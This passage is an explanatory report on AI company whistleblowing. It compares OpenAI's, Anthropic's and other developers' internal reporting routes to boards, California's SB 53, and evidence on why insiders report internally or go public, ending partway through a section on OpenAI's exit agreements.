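# Why AI company employees take safety concerns to the public instead of the board

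## What routes lead from an employee to the board of an AI company?

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both employ researchers who study how such systems could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping their operators' control. A researcher who thinks the company is handling such a danger badly can raise it internally, report it to a government agency, or tell the press and the public. Since 2024, some current and former employees have gone public through open letters, resignation posts, testimony to legislators and leaks to reporters.

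AI company employees have taken safety concerns to the public even though their employers run internal reporting systems and boards of directors can overrule managers. The most common explanations are that employees fear punishment, distrust boards that are close to the chief executive, or doubt that a report would change anything. Two others get less attention. Some employees may not know the internal route or may find that it does not cover their concern, and some problems, such as a race between rival companies, may be beyond the power of any single board. All five explanations depend in part on who opens a report, who decides what happens to it, and whether a director ever reads it.

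### What a board does, and two ways to reach it

A board of directors oversees a company but does not run it day to day. Anthropic described the standard arrangement when it announced its own governance structure. The board selects and oversees the leadership, especially the chief executive, and the leadership hires and manages everyone else. Stockholders elect the directors, can remove them, and can sue them if they neglect their legal duties. Some directors are usually company executives. The others, called independent directors, typically have their main work elsewhere and learn about the company largely from papers its managers send them.

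OpenAI and Anthropic have each changed who picks their directors. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint the directors of the business. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and gave it a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove directors. Under the original design, the Trust would come to elect a majority of the board within four years. The trustees influence Anthropic mainly by choosing directors, and they do not run the company or have authority over the board in daily decisions.

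That arrangement is changing. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on October 26, 2026. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the proposed structure would give the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, while the Trust would elect most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. How independent either company's board is in practice is a separate question from how a report reaches it.

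A board channel is any route by which an employee's concern reaches the directors, and it can be direct or filtered. On a direct route, a director receives the employee's own words in a letter, a conversation, or a hotline message that goes straight to a board committee. On a filtered route, a staff member receives and investigates the concern, then gives the directors a report or summary.

There are decent reasons to filter employees' concerns before they reach the board. Directors who meet a few times a year cannot weigh every disagreement about a test result, and the person filtering may well understand the issue better than any of them. Filtering becomes a problem when the concern is about a decision by the chief executive, because the people who summarize it for the board work for the chief executive and choose how to word it and when to deliver it.

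### One report at OpenAI

Suppose a researcher at OpenAI believes the company is about to release a model without finishing the tests it promised in its Preparedness Framework, its published rules on severe risks. The researcher would consult the Raising Concerns Policy, which OpenAI (2026) revised on January 12, 2026. The policy covers two kinds of concerns. Misconduct is a breach of law or company policy, including an intentional violation of the company's AI safety policies. An AI Safety Concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's products could harm customers, other people or society.

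The researcher's complaint could be either an AI Safety Concern or a report of misconduct. Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's first example of an AI Safety Concern, but if somebody skipped the tests on purpose, the same facts would also fit the definition of misconduct. OpenAI treats the two kinds of report differently once they are classified, but it does not explain how it classifies one that fits both.

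OpenAI asks staff to raise safety concerns first in ordinary conversation, such as research meetings, launch reviews and policy discussions, because it says resolving them is often a "high context endeavor". A researcher who is uncomfortable doing that, or who thinks the issue needs more attention, can go at any time to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a 24-hour service introduced in April 2024 that accepts anonymous reports (OpenAI, 2026). Both routes lead to Compliance, which also manages the Integrity Line.

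Compliance then reviews the report with what OpenAI calls relevant subject matter experts. It may conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making, or it may escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group, or the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says the review is meant to establish whether the right decision makers had sufficient information. A researcher who thinks that well-informed executives made a reckless choice could therefore lose every time, because the review does not judge the merits of their decision. OpenAI also says that the process is not a formal investigation and that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction. Compliance tells anonymous reporters when the review is over, but OpenAI sets no deadline for finishing the review.

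OpenAI handles misconduct reports more like investigations. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest, and assigns the report to a team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people, takes the findings to partners such as HR, and then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. The person who made the report should hear back within 30 days. OpenAI may also notify the board's Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are.

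OpenAI promises to share the researcher's name only with a limited number of people who need to know it. Reporting anonymously through the Integrity Line gives more protection, because the company cannot access metadata that could identify the reporter and any further questions go through the line. In the European Union, OpenAI also promises not to reveal a reporter's identity beyond authorised staff without explicit consent, unless the law requires it. That promise is in a country appendix, so a researcher in San Francisco cannot rely on it. Anonymous reporting also cannot hide someone's identity when only two or three people knew the facts.

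The three bodies with a formal safety role at OpenAI differ in how close they are to the board. The Safety and Security Committee is made up of directors, and in 2024 OpenAI gave it the power to delay a model's release. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI staff who review the evidence on a model's dangers and advise management, so a concern that reaches the Group has not yet reached a director. Much less is on record about the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, addressed an open letter to the Council, the Committee and the Group, and wrote that all three bodies held oversight responsibility for safety. OpenAI's January policy does not name the Council as a place to send reports.

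In November 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that employees can submit reports to a "board member or board committee", among other recipients. This was in response to a survey. Two months later, OpenAI published the revised policy, whose examples of recipients include managers, Compliance, HR, Legal and security investigators, but no directors. The examples are not exhaustive, so the policy does not rule out reporting to a director, but an employee who reads only the policy would not learn that the option exists.

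The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, also pointed out in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that OpenAI offers no direct path to the Safety and Security Committee for someone who reports a concern and disagrees with the outcome. Informal contact with the board is sometimes possible. Korbak and colleagues write that Balesni had discussed his work on cross-company safety commitments with board members and senior executives. But that was part of his job, and a junior engineer with no such project has no obvious way to start the conversation.

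The January text was a large revision of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), which listed the employee's manager, HR, the Legal team and the Integrity Line as suggested recipients for concerns and had no separate track for AI safety. The policy has since grown from three pages to thirteen. AIWI judged that OpenAI had wholly or partly met eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations, including a bigger role for Compliance and a smaller one for company lawyers. OpenAI's policy page still carried the January version in July 2026.

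### The same report at Anthropic

Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the published rules on the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Anthropic's reporting policy grew out of the RSP and has a narrower scope than OpenAI's. When Anthropic first published the reporting policy, AIWI stressed that it covered suspected breaches of the RSP, while other misconduct fell under policies that Anthropic had not made public. Anthropic revised the reporting policy internally in February 2026 and posted the new version on March 24. According to Anthropic (2026), the revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation, which should help those who are unsure whether they have anything to report.

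A researcher at Anthropic who suspects that the company is skipping a promised risk assessment can report it, by name or anonymously, through a tool from NAVEX, an outside hotline provider. By default the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The choice of recipient has since widened, and in the current version of the policy (3.4, July 8, 2026) the company promises more than one option, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO.

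The alternative matters because the RSO also approves decisions to develop or deploy models and, with the chief executive, makes the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. A complaint that the company released a model improperly would therefore go, by default, to one of the two people who signed off on the release. If a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, Anthropic guarantees that at least one recipient will be a board member. This is the clearest direct route to the board in either company's published rules. The RSP has no such guarantee for reports about the chief executive.

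Anthropic commits to investigating reports promptly, taking proportionate corrective action if a report holds up, and documenting the findings. Receiving and addressing reports is one of the listed duties of the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the governance section of the Responsible Scaling Policy assigns the investigation to nobody else. That section promises an anonymous option and protection from retaliation, but it does not specify who may learn a reporter's name. In the November 2025 survey, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its policy included technical protection for anonymous reporters and confidentiality for those who give their names.

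Anthropic updates its board every quarter on reports of potential noncompliance, including those it could not substantiate. If it concludes that a report is true and involves a material safety risk, it notifies the board promptly and may also tell the public. Including unsubstantiated reports is a strength, because management can't keep an awkward complaint from the board by finding against it. But the quarterly update gives directors only management's account of the reports, and a report that arrives just after one update may wait almost three months for the next.

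Anthropic employees can also reach the board without making a complaint. Before the company publishes a Risk Report, its periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, it collects criticism from staff. After the chief executive and the RSO approve the report, they must send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust with that internal feedback. A researcher who thinks the analysis is wrong can thus put the objection before directors as part of normal work, though usually only after the report is approved. But if a decision relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks competitors already create, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves.

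Anthropic has revised the RSP four times since it rewrote the document in February 2026, and its changelog records no change to the reporting of noncompliance. Two of the revisions affect who has access to information. In April the company gave the Trust regular briefings, the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and a veto over the choice of reviewers. In July it stopped promising the unredacted Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance and promised it to at least 200 employees instead, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Everyone else with regular clearance gets a lightly redacted copy, so fewer people will be able to notice if the full report leaves something out.

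### What California requires

Both policies are voluntary in that each company wrote its own and can rewrite it. Since 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has set minimum requirements for them. It became law in September 2025, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill in 2024. Analysts for the California Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower than the vetoed bill and "very light-touch".

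A single subsection of California's Labor Code requires large frontier developers to provide a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, summarises the definition of these developers as companies at the leading edge of AI with annual revenue above $500 million. The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act's rules for frontier developers.

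The bar for a catastrophic risk is high. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The other ground may be easier to use. A company can face a civil penalty under the Act for failing to follow its own published safety framework, so an employee who sees it break that framework may be able to report a legal violation without having to show a catastrophic risk.

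After a covered employee makes a report, the company must update them every month on the investigation and on what it has done in response. It must also share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors at least quarterly, but it does not have to share them with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

The natural reading of a duty to share the disclosures is that directors should see what the employee disclosed, which would make the route nearly direct. But the Legislature did not specify the full text, so a company might argue that a digest of cases satisfies the duty. The protection against a conflict of interest is also limited. The company does not have to show the report to an accused executive, but the Act does not forbid anyone from doing so. Officers also receive the disclosures alongside directors, so the Act does not give staff a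 private way to reach the board.

It also applies only to covered employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That plainly includes safety researchers but probably excludes most engineers and nearly everyone in sales. The Act's own ban on retaliation protects disclosures to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not name directors, so the courts would have to decide whether an independent director counts as a person with authority over a researcher.

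Enforcement is also uneven. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish required documents, report incidents or follow its framework. The duty to share reports with directors is in a different chapter, where the listed remedies are court orders and attorney's fees for those who sue. Each year from January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must also give the California Legislature anonymous totals of the reports that covered employees have made to that office. The Act requires no such count of internal reports, so outsiders will not learn from it how many reach a board.

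For OpenAI staff in particular, SB 53 fills gaps in the company's policy. AIWI found no commitment in the policy's January text to monthly updates during an investigation, quarterly reports to officers and directors, or a separate procedure for misconduct by senior leaders. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI may do all of these things in practice. OpenAI also opens its anonymous line to all personnel, although the law requires one only for covered employees. Anthropic already updates its board quarterly, as often as the law requires, but only on reports about the RSP.

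### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Little is public about the routes at the other large developers. AIWI noted in January 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published their whistleblowing policies. Google, however, told the Future of Life Institute that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) links to that code, which is a general one for the whole of Google. An employee of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, is also further from the board than an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic, because the board is that of Alphabet, Google's parent, which oversees a great deal besides AI.

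Google DeepMind said in the November 2025 survey that the people who handle reports can investigate senior management and bring in outside experts without asking permission. It also appears to have listed a board member or board committee among the possible recipients of reports, and promised that people who report concerns can escalate them if the company misses its deadlines. If so, it offers more on paper than what OpenAI or Anthropic has published. Nobody outside the company can check these answers against its internal policies.

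xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, keeps its policy private, on the ground that it applies only to xAI employees. Its answers changed markedly within a few months. In July 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that the HR department oversaw reports, that management had to approve any investigation before it began, and that employees could not report anonymously. By November it had put the compliance and legal department in charge, said that investigations no longer needed management's approval, and allowed anonymous reports, though without specifying any technical protection for the reporter's identity. In neither round did xAI list a director among the recipients. A report there could go to a manager, the lawyers, HR or a public authority.

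Meta was not among the five companies whose answers the Institute published in November. Microsoft is missing from both those answers and AIWI's list, so neither shows how a safety concern would get from one of its researchers to its directors. SB 53 applies to any of these companies that meets its definition of a large frontier developer, regardless of what the company has published.

The table sets the published routes side by side, with the legal minimum in the last row.

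| Company | First recipient | How and when directors hear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compliance, directly or through the Integrity Line, if ordinary discussion fails | At the company's discretion: the Safety and Security Committee for safety concerns, the Audit Committee for serious misconduct; no timetable in the policy |
| Anthropic (RSP breaches only) | The Responsible Scaling Officer by default, or another executive; a board member as well if the report concerns that officer | Summary every quarter; promptly if the company confirms a material safety risk |
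| Google DeepMind | Several offices, apparently including a board member or committee | No public timetable |
| xAI | Manager, legal department or HR (November 2025) | No public timetable |
| Meta | No published whistleblowing policy (January 2026) | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Not covered by AIWI or the Future of Life Institute | Unknown |
| Any large frontier developer under SB 53 | An anonymous internal process of the company's choosing | Disclosures and responses at least once a quarter |

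## Do insiders usually try the company first, and what stops those who do not?

In the available counts, at least half of whistleblowers told someone at work before they told anyone outside, which is evidence against the idea that employees simply skip internal routes. But the counts mostly cover unusual whistleblowers, such as winners of government rewards and the subjects of famous cases, and they don't distinguish between talking to a manager and writing to the board.

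### The SEC's three-quarters

AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, the text of a 2025 campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, claims that three-quarters of people who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first tried to resolve the matter inside their organisations. AIWI relies on a count from the SEC, which regulates American financial markets. Under a programme Congress created in 2010, the SEC pays people whose information leads to a successful case. If the SEC recovers at least $1 million, they can receive 10% to 30% of the money.

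According to the SEC's *2021 Annual Report*, about 60% of that year's award recipients were current or former insiders of the organisation they reported. More than 75% of those insiders, or roughly 45% of all recipients, had raised the matter with a supervisor, compliance staff or an internal reporting system, or "understood" that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. Most of the other recipients were outsiders, such as defrauded investors. The 75% figure includes employees who said nothing but assumed their boss knew, as well as those who filed a formal complaint.

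The 2021 figure is consistent with earlier years. Platt (2023), in *Going Dark(er)*, collected the equivalent sentence from each of the SEC's annual reports and found shares of between 80% and 85% every year from 2014 to 2020. The yearly figures aren't fully comparable, because in 2014 and 2020 the SEC counted only people who had raised the concern themselves, and several of the earlier figures cover all recipients up to that date instead of a single year's. The SEC dropped the statistic from its 2022 report without explanation. Platt, a law professor, suggests several possible reasons, including that the agency had found its records unreliable.

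SEC award recipients are not representative of insiders in general. To receive an award, a person has to notice wrongdoing, report it to the SEC, provide useful information, wait for the agency to win its case and then claim the money, and very few get that far. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) notes that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and 47 people received awards. That is about one recipient for every 530 tips, although many of the awards will have been for tips from earlier years.

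This selection could distort the share in either direction. Employees whose managers fixed the problem had no reason to contact the SEC, and the figures also exclude those who complained, got nowhere and gave up. Both groups used internal routes, so omitting them makes the internal share look too low. But the SEC may increase an award for someone who reported internally first, and an earlier internal report can help to excuse a delay in approaching the agency. Applicants therefore have a financial reason to try the company first, and to mention it afterwards. People who went only to a newspaper don't appear at all. It is hard to say which effect is largest.

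AIWI expects the share in AI to be as high or higher, partly because research depends on discussion. That seems right for the first conversation, since researchers argue about test results all the time and a worry about a model will often come up before anybody thinks of it as a report. It is less obvious for a formal complaint, because securities fraud is illegal and has a regulator that pays for tips, while many AI safety concerns involve no breach of the law.

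Beri and Baker got a lower figure from a different kind of sample. They drew 30 cases at random from the Government Accountability Project's and Wikipedia's public lists of notable whistleblowers, and researched each for between 90 minutes and three hours. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. In 15 cases the whistleblower first reported to someone inside the organisation, and in the other 15 to someone outside. By the final report, at least 83% had gone outside.

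Famous cases probably overstate how often people go outside, since a complaint that a company settles privately rarely makes anyone famous. Government employees also made up a large part of the sample, and intelligence was the most common industry. The 50% is therefore no better an estimate for AI companies than the SEC's 75% to 85%. The shift from internal to external reporting over time is more useful, because many of these people went to an outsider only after trying internally. The question for them is why that first attempt ended the way it did.

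### Twenty-two AI and technology cases

In March 2026, AIWI published a review that covers AI company employees more directly. AIWI started with more than 70 whistleblowing cases, kept those about AI safety risks or the leading AI companies, and has so far published 22. Six concern people who gave their names and 16 concern anonymous disclosures. AIWI worked from public sources, including news articles, company documents and records of congressional hearings. It invited the whistleblowers to check its accounts, though some did not reply, and it did not ask the companies for their versions of events.

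By AIWI's coding, the insider tried the company first in four of the six named cases: Timnit Gebru and Jack Poulson at Google, Lukasz Krupski at Tesla, and Shane Jones at Microsoft. AIWI labels these cases "internal" and then "external". It labels the cases of Frances Haugen at Facebook and Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI as external only, and combines Kokotajlo's with that of the other signatories of the Right to Warn letter. Yet AIWI wrote in its post announcing the review that internal channels "were attempted first" across the six cases. The review itself states more carefully that most insiders began internally.

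The internal attempts also differed. Poulson spent about a month asking for clarification about Dragonfly, a censored search engine Google was building for China, and then resigned. Gebru's manager approved a piece of her research on AI risks, but executives later blocked its publication. Krupski reported safety concerns at Tesla after helping to prevent an incident. AIWI's summaries of these three cases don't mention a board member.

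The anonymous cases are harder to interpret. For *Anonymous Sources*, AIWI tracked 30 selected anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of which related to AI safety. It codes all 16 as external, and most reached the public through journalists. These 16 from a single year outnumber the named cases AIWI documented across nearly a decade, and AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting has become far more common.

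That comparison needs some care because it counts news stories rather than people. One story relied on a single source, and another on more than 30 current and former workers at xAI. Several of the sources did not work for an AI company. Senior Pentagon officials were among the sources for a story about Anthropic's dispute with the US military, a former Pentagon contracting official discussed a contract with xAI, and federal employees described how the government was using xAI's chatbot. Another story, about slow progress on OpenAI's Stargate data centre project, concerns business execution more than safety. AI company employees therefore leaked safety concerns in fewer than 16 cases, though the number is still substantial.

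AIWI states that in every case the internal channels were missing, inadequate, or part of the problem, but its case entries rarely contain enough detail to check this. The clearest example of employees trying the company first is from xAI and its sister company X. Safety teams there repeatedly warned management that the companies' AI tools could be used to make sexual images of children, and former employees later spoke to the *Washington Post*. The entry on OpenAI's safety testing mentions no similar warnings. In that case, eight people told the *Financial Times* that the company had cut the time for tests from months to days. Some of them may well have objected at work, but an anonymous source has good reason not to mention an earlier complaint, since it would help the employer identify the source.

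AIWI also found that all six named cases led to some change at the company or public scrutiny of it. Searching the public record would tend to produce that result, because disclosures that achieved nothing are much harder to find.

### Telling a manager, using a hotline, reaching a director

Neither the SEC nor Beri and Baker counted how many people reached a board. The SEC's 75% covers employees who made a formal report as well as those who only believed a supervisor knew, so the figure would be the same even if no concern had gone further than the employee's own manager.

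Telling a manager requires no procedure and usually leaves no formal record. The manager may fix the problem, pass it on or forget it, and the employee may never learn which. A hotline creates a record and can hide the employee's name. But the report usually goes to staff, as it does at OpenAI, and the employee often cannot tell whether a director hears of it.

An employee might tell a manager about a skipped test, hear nothing for two months, and then sign an open letter without ever going to the board. This employee still reported internally first, so the SEC's figures could be accurate even if employees almost always bypass the board. The figures are, however, evidence against the claim that the typical insider goes to the press without first raising the concern at work.

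The possible explanations also apply at different points. Fear should matter most when an employee considers telling a manager, who would know who is complaining and may decide that person's next promotion. Someone who has never heard of the hotline cannot use it, even if they are not afraid to. Distrust of directors matters only if an employee has thought of approaching them, and many may never think of it.

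### Is it riskier to report inside?

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) follows the 75% figure with a claim that 95% of retaliation cases "documented by the SEC" involve people who first reported internally. AIWI adds that the National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, has urged insiders to be very cautious about internal channels for this reason.

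The 95% almost certainly comes from somewhere else. By the end of its 2021 financial year, the SEC had brought only four enforcement actions over retaliation, and no fraction of four comes to 95%. The number matches a result in *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues. The paper covers published decisions from 2010 to 2018 under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts, two laws that protect people who report financial wrongdoing. Decision-makers found illegal retaliation in 19 cases. In 18 of them (95%), the employee had reported only inside the company, and in the other, the employee had reported both inside and to the government.

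With only nineteen cases, a single different one would have moved the result by five percentage points. Kohn and colleagues also had a larger set of 102 cases, including ones the employee did not win, in which the record showed how the employee had reported. Of these employees, 91% had reported only internally, 5% only to the government and 4% to both.

Kohn chairs the National Whistleblower Center's board and is a founding partner of Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The firm's announcement, *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* (2024), presents the findings as support for stronger legal protection of internal reporters. This background may help explain why the firm reads the counts as a measure of risk, but it is no reason to doubt the counts themselves.

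The percentage of retaliation cases that involve internal reporters is different from the risk of retaliation for reporting internally. Suppose 1,000 insiders speak up, of whom 750 report inside first and 250 go straight outside. Suppose also that 100 of them suffer retaliation, and that 95 of those 100 had reported inside first. The retaliation rate is then 95 out of 750, or 12.7%, for the internal group and 5 out of 250, or 2%, for the external group. About seven in eight internal reporters would suffer no retaliation, so the 95% is not their chance of being punished. But internal reporting would still be about six times as risky, which would be a strong reason to avoid it.

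The two percentages cannot be combined like this because they describe almost entirely different people. Everyone in the SEC's 75% eventually went to the SEC, while nearly everyone in Kohn and colleagues' sample had gone only to their employer. A person who told a manager and later the SEC belongs in the first group, but Kohn and colleagues would have counted them among the few who reported to both.

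The result depends heavily on the share of *all* reporters who use an internal route, including the many who never contact a regulator. Neither source measures that share, and it could easily be above 75%. The table keeps the same 100 invented cases of retaliation, with 95 in the internal group, and changes only the number of people who report internally.

| Insiders out of 1,000 who report inside | Retaliation rate inside | Retaliation rate outside |
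|---|---|---|
| 750 | 12.7% | 2% |
| 950 | 10% | 10% |
| 980 | 9.7% | 25% |

If 95% of reporters use internal routes, the two are equally dangerous. Above that, going outside is worse.

Another problem is that court decisions cover only people who sued and whose cases got far enough to produce a published ruling. The SEC accepts anonymous tips, and a company cannot easily punish someone it cannot identify, so a lower rate of retaliation among external reporters might come more from anonymity than from the choice of route. A company may also fire someone the week after an internal complaint, before that person has thought of going to the government. Both sources compare reporting to the company with reporting to a regulator, but neither compares these routes with signing an open letter.

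Even so, retaliation against people who report internally is common enough to worry about. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) reports that 44% of US respondents said they had suffered retaliation for reporting misconduct, up from 22% in 2013. Among Beri and Baker's famous cases, the share was between 57% and 67%. These figures depend on what people regard as retaliation, which can be anything from being snubbed to being fired.

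### Fear and futility in the surveys

Surveys of ordinary workers, which avoid the bias towards people who won awards or became famous, suggest that most people who see misconduct report it. ECI's *Risk of Non Compliance* (2023) gives a global figure of 72%, which ECI calls a record.

The largest body of American evidence on what influences that choice comes from the US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), an independent agency that hears appeals from federal employees and studies the civil service. MSPB's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) draws on a 1992 survey with 13,432 respondents and a 2010 survey with more than 40,000, both of random samples. In 2010, 11.1% of respondents had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year, down from 17.7% in 1992. In both years, about a third of those who reported wrongdoing and believed they had been identified as the source perceived threats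 or reprisals.

MSPB also asked employees what would matter to them when deciding whether to report. Saving lives mattered more than punishment or reward, and whether the agency would act on the report mattered more than any fear of unpleasant consequences for themselves. This is the most direct comparison, in a large sample, of futility and fear as reasons for not reporting.

When asked why they would stay silent, people may say that nothing would change because it sounds better than admitting fear. The wrongdoing that most of these respondents had seen was also fairly undramatic. The most common type in 2010 was waste from a badly managed programme, at 38.9%, and only 4.6% named a substantial danger to public health or safety.

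Older federal surveys give some idea of how often fear of retaliation proves justified. MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) compares agencies surveyed in both 1980 and 1983. Among respondents who had reported something, 55% in 1980 and 53% in 1983 said nothing happened to them as a result. Perceptions can also change quickly. Government Executive's *Feds Reported 'Notable Levels' of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021* (2023) reports that perceived retaliation against whistleblowers rose from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016, then fell to 6.5% in 2021. These percentages are much lower than the one-third above, which covers only people who had reported something and been identified.

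Fear ranks somewhat higher in the private sector. White & Case's *2023 Global compliance risk benchmarking survey* (2023) reports that the worry employees cite most about using reporting systems is fear of retaliation (55%), followed by concern that nothing would be done (50%) and concern that reports were not anonymous (47%). Among respondents with revenues above $50 billion, the figures were 75%, 63% and 67%. Worry about anonymity is also largely a form of fear, which slightly widens the gap between fear and the belief that nothing would be done. The respondents seem to have answered on behalf of companies, so this is a second-hand account of what employees think.

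ECI's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024) also points towards fear. It reports that employees in workplaces with weak speak-up cultures doubt that their reports will stay confidential and keep quiet because they expect retaliation. According to VCU's *Compliance Corner*, a university compliance newsletter, only 8% of the more than 75,000 employees in the survey said they worked in a speak-up culture. That figure is surprisingly low given ECI's 72% reporting rate. ECI may define a speak-up culture strictly, or many people may report misconduct without feeling comfortable about it.

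In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act were about equally common deterrents. They judged that fear was a deterrent in 13 cases and absent in 5, with 12 unclear. Doubt was a deterrent in 12 cases and absent in 5, with 13 unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, that is 72% for fear and 71% for doubt. Social pressure, such as working in a place that strongly discourages whistleblowing, was a deterrent in 14 of the 21 clear cases. All 30 people spoke up, including those who faced these deterrents.

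"Fear" in these surveys may include fear of quite mild consequences. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees and found that most had at some point kept a concern from a supervisor. Their most common reason was fear of being seen or labelled negatively, and of damaging relationships they valued. A company can ban dismissals and demotions for speaking up, but it can do little to stop colleagues from thinking of someone as difficult.

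Fear of retaliation and doubt that reporting will work also interact. In a simple model, reporting is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than *q* × *C*, where *p* is the chance that the report fixes the problem, *B* is the value of fixing it, *q* is the chance of retaliation and *C* is the harm retaliation would do. If *B* is 100, *C* is 20 and *q* is 30%, the expected harm is 6, so the report needs more than a 6% chance of success. Better protection that cuts *q* to 10% would lower that threshold to 2%, but an employee who puts the chance of success at 1% would still reasonably stay silent. For someone who is sure that management has already decided, *p* is zero, so no amount of protection would make reporting worthwhile.

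Fear alone also doesn't explain well why employees go public. A signed open letter usually provokes a company more than a complaint to Compliance, so someone who is mainly afraid would probably say nothing, leak anonymously, or wait until after leaving. An employee who expects the internal route to fail has a better reason to accept the extra exposure, as long as publicity seems more likely to work. AIWI's many anonymous cases would fit a mixture of fear and doubt, with people who doubt the company will act but still want to keep their jobs.

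### Do these results apply to AI researchers?

None of these surveys singles out researchers at AI companies, whose position differs from that of most federal employees, most obviously in money. A researcher with several job offers can replace a salary quickly, which ought to weaken the threat of dismissal. Beri and Baker mention a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

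Beri and Baker draw the opposite conclusion from this. They argue that people with such lucrative careers have more to lose, and that the social consequences of speaking up may be severe because the industry is small and tight-knit. Which view is right probably depends on whether other companies would still hire the whistleblower. Dismissal is an inconvenience for someone who can find another job in the field, but someone with a reputation for leaking could lose access to the few places that do this work at all. More than salary can be at stake, as it was for Kokotajlo, who risked company shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

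Employees who report concerns can face consequences even if they keep their jobs. One insider told AIWI that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Being left out of meetings could be a serious loss to a researcher who joined a company to influence how it handles safety, and an offer from a rival would not make up for it. AIWI also reports that AI employees suspect reporting would be ineffective, but it does not say how many people it interviewed or how it chose them.

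Of the survey findings, MSPB's result on saving lives probably applies best to AI researchers. A researcher who believes that an AI model could contribute to mass deaths has an unusually strong reason to tell somebody. In the simple model, *B* becomes very large and the personal consequences matter less, so silence is harder to justify and the main question is who is most likely to act. The belief that a report would be futile should therefore influence AI researchers more than the average federal employee, although this is a prediction.

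A federal employee who reports theft can expect an investigator to establish whether it happened. But many AI safety disputes are about how much risk is acceptable, and the executives may already know all the facts. OpenAI's review of safety concerns does not judge the merits of a decision, so a researcher there could lose such a dispute without suffering any retaliation.

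## Does fear of retaliation explain why boards are bypassed?

Fear of retaliation probably keeps some AI company employees quiet, and OpenAI has given its staff concrete reasons to fear it. It is less obvious why someone afraid of retaliation would go to the public instead of the board.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release that included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The promise had no end date, and they also had to agree not to reveal that it existed. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, made the terms public that month.

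OpenAI's leverage was equity, because it paid researchers partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. They earned these units gradually over several years. People who resign ordinarily keep the equity they have already earned, called vested equity, but OpenAI's papers allowed it to cancel the vested units of a leaver who refused to sign. It could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales in which staff exchanged units for cash. OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, so anyone excluded had few other ways to get money for their units.

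AIWI reports that the agreements bound more than 500 former employees for life. The figure comes from a post on LessWrong, an internet forum popular with AI safety researchers, so it is best treated as a rough estimate.

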